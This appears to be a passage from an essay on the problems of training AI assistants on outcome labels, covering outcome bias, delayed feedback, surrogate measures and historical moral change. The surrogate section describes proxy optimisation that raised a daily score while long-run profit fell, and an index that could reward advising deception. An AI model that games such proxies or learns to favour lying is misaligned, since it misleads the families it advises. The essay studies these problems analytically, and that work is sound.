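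There is better evidence for outcome bias, in which people rate a decision by its result even when they know the odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and gave it a lower rating if they read that the man had died.

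Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this with a much larger sample and a plan published in advance. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included a version of it in a survey of American adults. Experts show the bias too. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, Dutch supervisors scored trainee doctors' diagnostic decisions in cases that differed only in a final sentence about how the patient did.

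| Who rated the decision | Scale | Average after a good outcome | Average after a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 students (1988) | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 692 people recruited online (2023) | −3 to 3 | 1.78 | 0.68 |
| 2,058 American adults (2025) | −3 to 3 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| 62 supervisors of trainee doctors | 1 to 10 | 6.26 | 5.25 |

Telling raters to be fair may not be enough to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had all shown the bias anyway. In the replication, most people thought outcomes should count, but the 44 who disagreed still gave an average rating of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure.

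Luck can even reverse the ranking of two decisions. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card would win them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew what was in the other. The classmate drew from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has relatively few red cards. But when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

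### Hindsight in AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges, and these models may not share human biases. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested several models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models estimated how likely each result was. In separate conversations, they learned that one result had happened and had to ignore it when predicting.

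GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all gave the reported result a slightly lower probability than they had without knowing it, the reverse of Fischhoff's finding. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.9 points when Jhang removed the instruction to set the result aside. The models may be overcorrecting when a prompt tells them to ignore something, but Jhang could not identify the cause. The models may also have seen the situations in their training data. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgments of clinical cases did shift with the outcome, as hindsight bias would predict. Adjusting every AI judge for the human bias could therefore make some of them worse.

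Less is known about outcome bias in models. Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people using their answers to hundreds of questions, and the twins' answers to the outcome-bias question differed from those people's. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found almost no correlation between people's ratings on this question and their twins' ratings. A twin is therefore a poor guide to how the person it imitates would react to bad luck, but these results don't establish whether AI judges are more or less biased than people.

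*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a related, better-known weakness called "fallacy oversight", in which a model acting as judge overlooks errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. A developer could test directly for outcome bias by giving the judge the same advice and stated odds twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. If the judge is rating the advice, its score should not change.

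### How much one result should count

Judging a decision by its outcome isn't always a mistake. Baron and Hershey gave people everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome should have made no difference. But when a judge can't see the reasoning, a bad result is some evidence that the reasoning was bad. Baron and Hershey point out that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) returns to the question of when such judgments are justified.

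Suppose sound advice turns out well 70% of the time and unsound advice 50% of the time, and a judge who hasn't read the advice thinks it equally likely to be either. After one bad result, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | bad result) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375

One bad result should lower the probability that the advice was sound from 50% to 37.5%, and one good result should raise it to about 58%. Even seven good results and three bad ones, the average for sound advice, would raise it from 50% to only about 69%. A judge who has read the advice and is 95% sure it was sound should still be about 92% sure after a bad result.

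That evidence concerns only what the decision-maker believed about the risks. As Baron and Hershey note, an outcome reveals nothing about what she valued.

More cases help, but the number required grows quickly as the difference between two policies shrinks. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of an assistant gives advice that turns out well more often. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of cases needed for each version is about

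n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Success rates | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 93 |
| 60% and 50% | about 390 |
| 52% and 50% | about 9,800 |

A comparison of two versions of an already decent assistant will probably fall closer to the bottom row, which would mean following nearly 20,000 families for months. Training can make progress without a significant result at every step, because small adjustments from many noisy labels add up, but it still requires collecting a great many labels.

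Collecting more labels won't help if raters react to bad luck differently depending on the advice. Aiyer and colleagues cite research which found that people regret a failure more when it follows from action than from inaction. Suppose families take off 5 points for a hip that breaks after a move and only 2 for one that breaks at home. With the risks given earlier, the average rating would be −0.5 for moving and −0.4 for staying. An assistant trained on those ratings would learn to recommend staying at home, even though that doubles the number of broken hips.

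### Moral luck

If luck can affect whether someone acted wrongly, a bad label for an unlucky decision might be correct. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *Moral Luck* (1979) that we often judge people as though it can. Suppose two drivers have both neglected to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them, who can't stop in time and kills her, while the other gets home safely. We blame the first driver far more, although they differ only in something neither controlled. Nagel thought this conflicts with our belief that people are responsible only for what they control, and he didn't think we could easily give up either the belief or the way we judge.

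Bernard Williams, in an essay with the same title, went further in one kind of case. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in the hope of becoming a great artist. The painter can't know in advance whether he has the talent. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, and that even success might not justify it to the painter's family. The reason for a failure also matters. If he turns out to be a bad painter, his project has failed and he was not justified. If an injury on the journey stops him from ever painting, nobody finds out whether he would have been justified. Similarly, if the daughter is betting that her father will come to like the care home, her bet fails if he never does, but it remains undecided if he dies in a traffic accident on the way there.

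Critics reply that a decision should be judged only by what the person could have foreseen. Both drivers took the same risk, so they were equally careless, even though the one who killed a child owes her parents something that the other driver doesn't and will feel much worse. In real life we rarely know exactly how careless someone was, so a death is some evidence of greater carelessness. Baron and Hershey give this as a reason for punishing people more when they cause more damage.

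This seems right about the drivers. Gauguin is a harder case, because before he left he had little evidence for estimating his odds. But he knew that his evidence was poor and what his family stood to lose, so we can still ask whether it was reasonable to take that risk with other people's lives, though we can't answer by looking at his later paintings.

Developers don't have to settle this dispute. Someone who thinks the unlucky driver is more to blame would still have advised both drivers to get their brakes checked. An assistant gives its advice before anyone knows who will be lucky, so it needs to learn which advice was best given what it could have known.

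### When to reward results

A developer may still have reason to reward actual results. Consequentialists care about what happens, but they can also ask which kind of praise and blame leads to the best behavior. Brian Tomasik's essay *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (2013) answers this question by comparing moral praise to rewards in reinforcement learning.

One of his examples is a girl called Mariko, whose family would otherwise leave the fish it catches to suffocate. She tries to kill each fish instantly by destroying its brain. She succeeds 99% of the time, but when she misses, the fish may suffer more than if she had left it alone. If a success is worth +1, a miss −1 and suffocation 0, her method is worth an average of 0.98 per fish. Someone who praised her for every success and blamed her for every miss would sometimes blame her for bad luck, but over hundreds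 of fish she would still learn to use the better method, without anyone having to work out the odds for her.

He contrasts this with a fair coin. If it lands heads, one more chicken suffers on a factory farm, and if it lands tails, two chickens are spared. Each toss spares a net 0.5 chickens on average, so it is right to toss the coin. When people already know the odds, results add only noise, and someone who learned only from results might stop tossing after a few heads even though the odds hadn't changed.

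Results are also a poor guide when something happens only once. Tomasik mentions the Cuban Missile Crisis, which could easily have ended in nuclear war. The people who caused the crisis don't deserve credit just because war was avoided.

He therefore recommends rewarding actual results when cases are frequent and mistakes do little harm, and expected results when cases are few, failure would be disastrous or the odds are well known. Expected results are easier to manipulate, however, because people can "cheat" by adjusting their beliefs until the option they prefer looks best.

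Care-home advice falls between these cases. Many families face the decision, but each faces it once, the results take months and a mistake can be fatal. For such cases, Tomasik suggests starting from what people already know and letting new results change it slowly. A developer might begin with the best published figures on falls and distress after a move and adjust them as thousands of families report back, so that a single broken hip would not change the assistant's advice very much.

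### Reducing the role of chance

Developers can also try to remove luck from the labels themselves by averaging over many simulated futures. If the world model's estimate of the risk of a broken hip is 10%, the share of 100 simulated futures with a broken hip will typically be within about 3 percentage points of that. But averaging doesn't correct errors in the world model.

How raters see the futures also matters. If they score each one separately, they may still penalize a broken hip more after a move than at home, and the average will include that bias. It would be safer to tell them that the father broke his hip in 10 of 100 futures after moving and in 20 of 100 at home. But a table of frequencies leaves out details such as what his evenings are like, which were a large part of the reason for showing people the future.

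A simulator that is given the ending might also put hints of it into earlier events, which would make the ending look easier to predict than it was. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined simulated patients used to test AI doctors. The programs that generate these patients' medical test results are usually given the final diagnosis. The paper ran five tests and found no sign that the diagnosis leaked into the laboratory results. But laboratory results are mostly numbers, and a story about a family leaves more room for hints.

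Another remedy is to compare the advice with the option not taken. A simulator can make this comparison more precise by using the same chance events in both futures, such as the same bout of flu in January. Suppose the six-month score has a standard deviation of 4 under either option. If the two futures are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(16 + 16), or about 5.7. If shared events give the scores a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation falls to √(32 − 2 × 0.8 × 16), or about 2.5, and the developer needs only a fifth as many pairs of futures for the same precision. But the two futures can't share some kinds of luck, such as which nurse is on duty the night a patient gets out of bed.

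With real families, the developer would have to compare those who moved a parent with those who didn't. Families often move a parent because the parent's health is getting worse, so moving could look harmful even if it helped. Randomly assigning the advice would solve this, but would be acceptable only where the assistant had no idea which option was better.

People can also misuse the comparison with the option not taken. Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a man's choice of a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. Students rated the choice 15.1 when told the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 when told it would have paid. The gamble's result was a second source of luck that biased their ratings. A rater should therefore see how the other option usually turns out, not how it would have turned out in one case.

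Developers could also score forecasts separately from values. A scoring rule would grade the assistant's forecasts of falls and distress, as in the forecasting experiments, and people who didn't know the outcome would judge how the assistant weighed those risks against the promise. Hiding the outcome is safer than asking raters to ignore it, since Fischhoff's students couldn't ignore it. If raters have to know the outcome, considering the decision-maker's reasons first may help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to people's intentions reduced outcome bias.

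*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses a similar separation to evaluate AI systems that make medical decisions. It judges each decision by the evidence available at the time. A separate check uses later evidence to detect whether the system relied on information it shouldn't have had yet, but doesn't score the quality of care.

Scoring the two parts separately has two drawbacks. The forecasts still need thousands of outcomes, and the judgments about values again become a form of immediate approval, made by people who haven't seen what a move is like. A developer could partly address the second drawback by having raters first read accounts from many other families, including those whose parent settled and those whose parent didn't, in their true proportions. The raters would then judge the advice knowing what usually follows a broken promise of this kind, but not whether this father was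 one of the unlucky ones.

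## What long delays cost and how they might be shortened

An assistant keeps giving advice while its developer waits to collect thousands of outcomes. If 100 families a day ask about care homes and the developer learns how each decision went six months later, the assistant will have advised about 18,000 families before the first result arrives.

### The price of waiting in theory

Learning theorists study this problem with a simple model. A learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, such as "move" and "stay at home", and earns a reward between 0 and 1. It sees each reward d decisions later and never learns what the other options would have earned. Its regret is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the single best option.

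Delay does the least harm when each option's rewards vary randomly around an average that doesn't change. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) proved in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay then adds at most a fixed amount to the regret, which is the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Suppose two options' average rewards differ by 0.1, and results arrive 1,000 decisions late. At most 1,000 choices of the worse option can be awaiting results at any time, so the delay adds at most 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the regret, whether the learner makes 10,000 decisions or 10 million.

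The method keeps a queue of incoming results for each option. When an ordinary learning algorithm selects an option, it gets the next result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps choosing the option until a result arrives. This works because, in a stable world, one result for an option is as informative as another. The extra regret comes from the repeated choices made while waiting.

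If rewards can change arbitrarily, an old result may describe conditions that no longer hold. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, showed that the best regret anyone can guarantee over T decisions is then of the order of

√((K + d)·T)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows what this gives for two options and 10,000 decisions.

| Delay in decisions | √((K + d)·T) | Per decision |
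|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 1,010 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3,165 | 0.32 |

A delay of 1,000 decisions makes the figure about 22 times larger. The formula describes how regret grows and leaves out constants, so 3,165 is not a forecast of the actual loss. But the difference from the stable case is large, and here the regret that delay adds keeps growing with the number of decisions.

An older and simpler method is to run d + 1 copies of a learner in rotation, so each copy gets the result of its last decision before its next turn. With a delay of 1,000, each copy makes only about ten of the 10,000 decisions and learns almost nothing. The guarantee for this method is √((d + 1)·K·T), which is 4,474 for two options. For 100 options it is more than 31,000, which is useless because a learner can't lose more than 10,000 over 10,000 decisions. The formula of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gives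 about 3,300 for 100 options.

Real delays are also uneven, and some families reply in a week while others take a year. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, studied tasks with several steps and unequal delays. In two of their cases, regret grows with √(number of tasks + total delay). If 10 results out of 10,000 arrive 1,000 tasks late and the rest arrive at once, this square root rises only from 100 to 141. A few very late replies therefore do little damage to learning, as long as the developer doesn't hold up everything else to wait for them.

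Advice about care homes probably lies between the two extremes. A father's chance of settling in depends on staffing, medicine and his own illness, which change, but not arbitrarily from one day to the next.

### Costs outside the formulas

In the stable case, the fixed loss becomes negligible when spread over millions of later decisions, but it falls entirely on the people who asked first. In the earlier example, moving carries a 10% risk of a broken hip and staying at home carries 20%. If the assistant wrongly advised all 18,000 families to stay at home, and they did, about 1,800 more fathers would break a hip than if they had all moved. Better advice for later families would not make up for that. A developer could limit the harm by trying new advice on a few hundred families first, though if the advice is good, everyone else has to wait for it.

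The developer may also have replaced the model before the results arrive. If it releases a new version every three months and collects verdicts after six, each verdict is about advice from a model two versions old. If the old model usually told daughters to move their fathers and the new one usually suggests a trial stay, the developer learns little about trial stays from thousands of verdicts on moving. It can still train a reward model on the old advice and its results, then use it to score the new model's answers. The scores work for answers similar to the old ones but are guesses for the rest, and training will tend to push the new model toward any answers the reward model overrates.

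Labels can also go out of date as circumstances change. A care home that was short of nurses in January may have hired more by July, so a label that is correct for one family may be misleading for the next. This was less of a problem for Turtel and colleagues, because their forecasts reached at most several weeks ahead. Discarding old labels keeps the data current but leaves fewer of them, which makes it even harder to detect a difference between two versions of an assistant.

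### Ninety days at a produce wholesaler

Even after the results are known, someone has to work out which earlier decision caused them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tests this skill with a simulated business called SMB Bench. Over 90 days, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler whose customers include six restaurants and caterers. Each morning it starts a new conversation, with access to the business's records and a notebook it has kept. In some versions of the simulation, customers who receive less than they ordered gradually order less, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce their orders by two-thirds. The model can prevent this by turning on a protection that buys missing items locally, at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

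Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of the models, at $7,749 a quarter, compared with $6,412 for the rule and $10,795 for a program that followed experienced wholesalers' practices.

The researchers looked more closely at nine of the models, using 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortfalls. In 21.4% of these quarters, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. In only 3.7%, it wrote this and also protected all six customers within three days. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 quarters but protected all six customers within three days in none of them. In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the fall in orders to outside demand on day 33 and didn't turn on the protection until day 71.

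These percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they were. A model that protected everyone from the start had no falling orders to explain, and GPT-6 Astra already covered 93.5% of its customers' products by day 14. The notes are also an incomplete record of why a model acted. Still, the gap between diagnosis and action appeared elsewhere. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount.

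In one run of Gemini 4 Argon, the cause was easier to find because the model had a comparison group by accident. It had protected two customers on day 2 and left four unprotected. By day 10, orders from the four had fallen by about half while the other two ordered as before, so the model protected the four that morning. The daughter has no comparison group, and neither does an AI judge that reads the record of her father's six months and has to decide whether the move or the dementia made him withdrawn.

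Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on recorded consequences. They took archived quarters, restored the business to a morning between days 60 and 85, and had the model continue from there four times. A continuation earned a reward if it ended with more profit than the original run. All the continuations shared the same past and later chance events, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions. Starting late in the quarter also cut the period over which the training had to assign credit from 90 days to between 5 and 30.

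The table compares the model before and after training, in 12 quarters at a business it had not seen.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times it withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The training made the model more consistent without making it noticeably better at diagnosis. The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain could be zero. Both versions were also instructed to protect every customer from the first day, a rule the researchers had worked out from other businesses' records, so the model learned to follow a good rule rather than discover one. To follow it, the model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases because it held too little stock.

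A developer could use the same method for simulated families, restoring the simulation to the week when the father stopped eating and trying four different replies. But Bansal and colleagues could use profit as an agreed measure of success, which the family case lacks, and nobody can restore a real family to an earlier week.

### Early measurements in place of late ones

A developer who can't wait a year for an outcome might use a measurement available after a month instead. Medical researchers call this a surrogate, as when they use tumor size in place of survival. Choosing a surrogate by intuition is risky, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements according to how well they predict the late outcome.

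The method requires two datasets. The first includes early measurements and who received a treatment, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The second, usually older, includes the early measurements and the late outcome, but needn't include who was treated. Researchers use the second dataset to work out how to predict the late outcome from the early measurements, then make that prediction for everyone in the first. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people.

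Suppose records of past families show that each extra hour of sleep a carer gets after one month predicts 0.5 points more on a well-being scale after a year, while each evening a week that the parent asks to go home predicts 0.2 points less. A new version of the assistant increases carers' sleep by 0.4 hours, but parents ask to go home on an extra half an evening a week. The predicted effect after a year is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1 points.

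This estimate is right only under three assumptions:

- **Fair comparison:** nothing hidden influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measurements carry the whole effect, so once we know them and the person's background, knowing who was treated tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
- **Comparability:** the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data.

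Researchers need surrogacy when the late outcome is missing, but they can't test it then. Athey and colleagues therefore tried it on a 1980s California job-training program whose participants other researchers had followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside, where officials had randomly assigned welfare recipients to the program, and estimated those results using data from three other places.

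| Evidence used | Estimated effect on employment, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All nine years in Riverside | 6.4 |
| Average effect over the first six quarters | 11.7 |
| Surrogate index from the first quarter | 1.1 |
| Surrogate index from the first six quarters | 6.1 |

The program's effect faded, so anyone who assumed the early gains would last would have overestimated the effect by almost half its early size. The six-quarter index came close to the true figure seven and a half years sooner. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business, where an index available after the first month matched the effect on 18-month revenue. By contrast, choosing whom to target by maximizing the first months' revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

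The job-training result is encouraging but fragile. An index from the first quarter alone would have been badly wrong, and the researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of data. The comparability assumption failed their own test, although the estimate was still good. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have fit anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked across several studies, which would help with similar programs later.

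A surrogate can even suggest that a harmful change is beneficial. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of users who stay. One cause is an unmeasured factor that affects both. For example, people who already like a product use it more and stay longer, so past data make extra use look more valuable than it is. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for dealing with these factors. Many companies use a simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes practitioners who estimate the long-run effect by taking the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. If users like flattery now but are worse off for it later, this method will estimate a benefit where there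 is harm, whatever positive conversion factor is used.

Training adds a further problem because it reinforces whatever raises the reward, whereas the job-training program was not adjusted to raise the index. When Bansal and colleagues optimized a daily measure of how well a model restocked single items, the daily scores rose but the 90-day profit fell.

For moral questions, surrogacy can fail completely. Suppose one version of the assistant advises the daughter to tell her father that the move is permanent, and another advises her to say he is staying for only two weeks. After a month, the fathers who heard the lie may be calmer and their daughters may sleep just as well, in which case an index built from calmness and sleep would favor lying.

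The index misses some later consequences. The father may realize in the fourth month that he isn't going home and stop trusting his daughter, which the developer could detect by waiting longer and measuring trust. But if lying to him was wrong in itself, it was wrong whatever happened to his calmness, her sleep or his trust. Two families could have identical measurements and still differ in whether the daughter deceived her father. The developer would have to score the lie directly, using a moral standard that the index can't supply. The older data would help only if someone had already judged which families in it acted rightly.

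### Predicting what people would think with more time

Some good judgments are slow because they require thought or research, not because events have yet to happen. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict the slow ones. If checking a lecture for errors takes five hours and a first impression takes 30 seconds, one slow judgment takes as long as 600 quick ones. The method could save a lot of time if first impressions differ from careful judgments in predictable ways.

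Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people compared two quantities, for example by judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it over the next minute, then again over three more minutes. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true. They had up to eight minutes in total and could search the web.

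The researchers concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good test of the idea. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. They could hardly distinguish real differences between people from noise, so a model couldn't learn much by comparing similar people. The way people answered did differ between questions, but the algorithms of the time could not exploit this. Better models might, although four or eight minutes is also little time for people to change their minds.

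Evans's slides *Predicting Slow Judgment* suggest having an agent take the action that people would approve of most after slow judgment, much as in Christiano's approval-directed agents. On its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought, the research organization that worked on the project, connects it to a plan for training fast systems to predict the judgments of people who have more and more help. Ought has discontinued the app it used to collect the data. Current models still have difficulty predicting careful opinions, as Claude Fable 5's score on *TASTE* shows.

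For the daughter's question, this approach has an advantage over surrogates because it addresses how she weighs the promise. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 quick verdicts that the promise doesn't matter, then pays 200 of those raters to spend a week thinking and talking it over. Half of the 200 judged cases in which the father still remembers the promise, and 30 of those 100 change their minds, compared with 5 of the other 100. A model could learn that quick dismissals are less reliable when the father remembers, and apply this to the remaining 9,800 verdicts without waiting for more raters to reconsider.

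But the raters who changed their minds were not necessarily right. In Evans and colleagues' tasks, the researchers could check slow judgments against the whale's weight or the fact-checkers' ruling. Someone who thinks about a promise for a week may notice what she overlooked, or may find better excuses for what she wanted to do anyway. Slow judgment also gives raters no experience of the move itself, so they would still need to read other families' accounts first.

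### Replaying nine centuries

Moral opinion sometimes changes over generations, which is too long for a developer to wait, but history provides a record of past changes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this record in *ProgressGym* to study whether AI could learn how moral opinion develops. They worry that models trained on present-day preferences will reinforce our mistakes and make them harder to correct, as might have happened if people in 1700 had all consulted assistants trained on the views of their time.

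Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of texts written between 1221 and 2022 and trained two language models for each of nine centuries to stand in for people of the time. They summarized each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to questionnaires about moral dilemmas and worldviews. An AI system then learned from the answers of each century's model in chronological order.

In one of the challenges, the system had to anticipate later values. For each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st, the challenge measured the system's greatest similarity to the values of that century or any later one. The system's score at each step was the sum of these nine measurements. A system that matched only the 21st century's values would therefore get credit nine times, while one that matched only the 13th century's would get it once.

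Qiu and colleagues compared systems that retrained on each century's preferences with systems that extrapolated. If people's preference between two answers went from −1 in one century to +1 in the next, linear extrapolation would predict +3 for the century after that. The researchers would then include that comparison three times in the training data.

Extrapolation did not clearly help. The best score for anticipating later values, 31.7, came from a system that only kept retraining on current preferences. With the same training algorithm, the more elaborate of two kinds of extrapolation scored 30.1. With RLHF, that kind of extrapolation scored 29.5 and retraining scored 23.3. The researchers call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive".

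One obstacle is the small number of independent cases. Nine centuries contain only eight changes from one century to the next, all in a single history, and more than 99% of the documents are in English. The researchers asked over 5,000 questions, but more questions about the same eight changes don't add more histories. A method that guesses the direction of each change by tossing a coin will get at least six of the eight right about 14% of the time. If researchers try ten such methods independently, there is about a 79% chance that at least one will do that well. Records from other cultures would help, although societies that trade with and conquer each other are not independent either.

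Knowledge from later periods can also leak into models of earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern texts, and trained it further on old ones. They also used another modern model to clean up the documents and translate old or foreign language into modern English. A model of the 18th century built this way might appear to predict the abolition of slavery because its training data included later accounts of it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models had a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

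Training from scratch on old texts removes the largest leak, and developers began doing this in 2025 and 2026. One family of such models, Ranke-4B, has versions trained on texts up to cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Smaller leaks can remain, for example if a library lists a 1950 edition under the date of the original, or if developers use modern examples to teach the model to hold a conversation. Earlier periods also have less text to train on, so a model might fail to anticipate moral change only because it was too weak.

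Even a model with perfectly clean data could get hints from the questions. Researchers ask about slavery and votes for women because they know opinion on them changed. A fairer test would also include opinions that stayed the same or reversed, and would compare the model with the simple forecast that nothing will change.

A model could probably anticipate some changes. Old texts contain minority arguments that later won, and a model might recognize that the majority had no good answer to them. It might also notice a trend, such as a steady decline in support for a punishment. It is much less clear how a model would arrive at a moral concept that nobody had yet expressed. Qiu and colleagues think new concepts have been a primary force in moral progress, and that extrapolation alone doesn't explain where they come from. They suggest also having AI systems work on moral philosophy, but the developer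 would need another way to decide which of their ideas were good.

### Later opinion as a label

Even if a model learned to predict what people will think in 2100, a developer who rewarded it for agreeing with them would be assuming that their opinions will be better than ours. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because they assume nothing in advance about the direction of moral progress. But by giving more credit for resembling later centuries, they do assume that morality improves over time.

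There is a reasonable case for that assumption. Later generations know more facts and have seen how more social arrangements worked out. They can read earlier generations' arguments as well as their own. They may also have heard from people whom earlier generations silenced, as in Anderson's account of abolition. Someone in 1750 who wanted to correct her moral errors would have done well to adopt many of the views common in 2000.

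However, we are making that last judgment by the standards of our own time, and we would probably judge much the same way if values had only drifted. Suppose a society's values moved one step left or right at random each century. The typical distance from today's values would be 1 step a century ago and √8 (about 2.8) steps eight centuries ago. People looking back would see their ancestors gradually approaching the views they now hold, and might call it progress. In some of the ProgressGym questionnaires, the values of two centuries tended to be less alike the further apart the centuries were, which we would expect from either progress or drift.

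Opinion can also change because of power. Governments control schools, conquerors impose their laws, and rich people can pay to spread their views. A model trained on German texts from 1925 and rewarded for anticipating public opinion in 1938 would have learned to be more antisemitic. Using opinion over longer periods might avoid temporary reversals like this one, but slavery lasted for centuries, and someone who judged by long-lasting opinion in 1700 would have concluded that it was acceptable.

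It would be better to judge a later opinion by how people came to hold it, as Anderson does with abolition. But then historians would have to judge each case, because the date alone wouldn't be enough to determine the label. Their judgments would be partly moral, since they would have to decide whose objections deserved consideration.

AI assistants may make later opinion less useful as a label, because they will help form it. In another ProgressGym challenge, the AI learns from a model of people, and that model also learns from the AI's answers. Something similar could happen with the daughter's question. If assistants spend 50 years telling families that promises to people with dementia don't bind them, most people may come to agree. A developer who used that consensus to grade the original advice would give it a high mark, even if the advice was the only reason opinion had changed.
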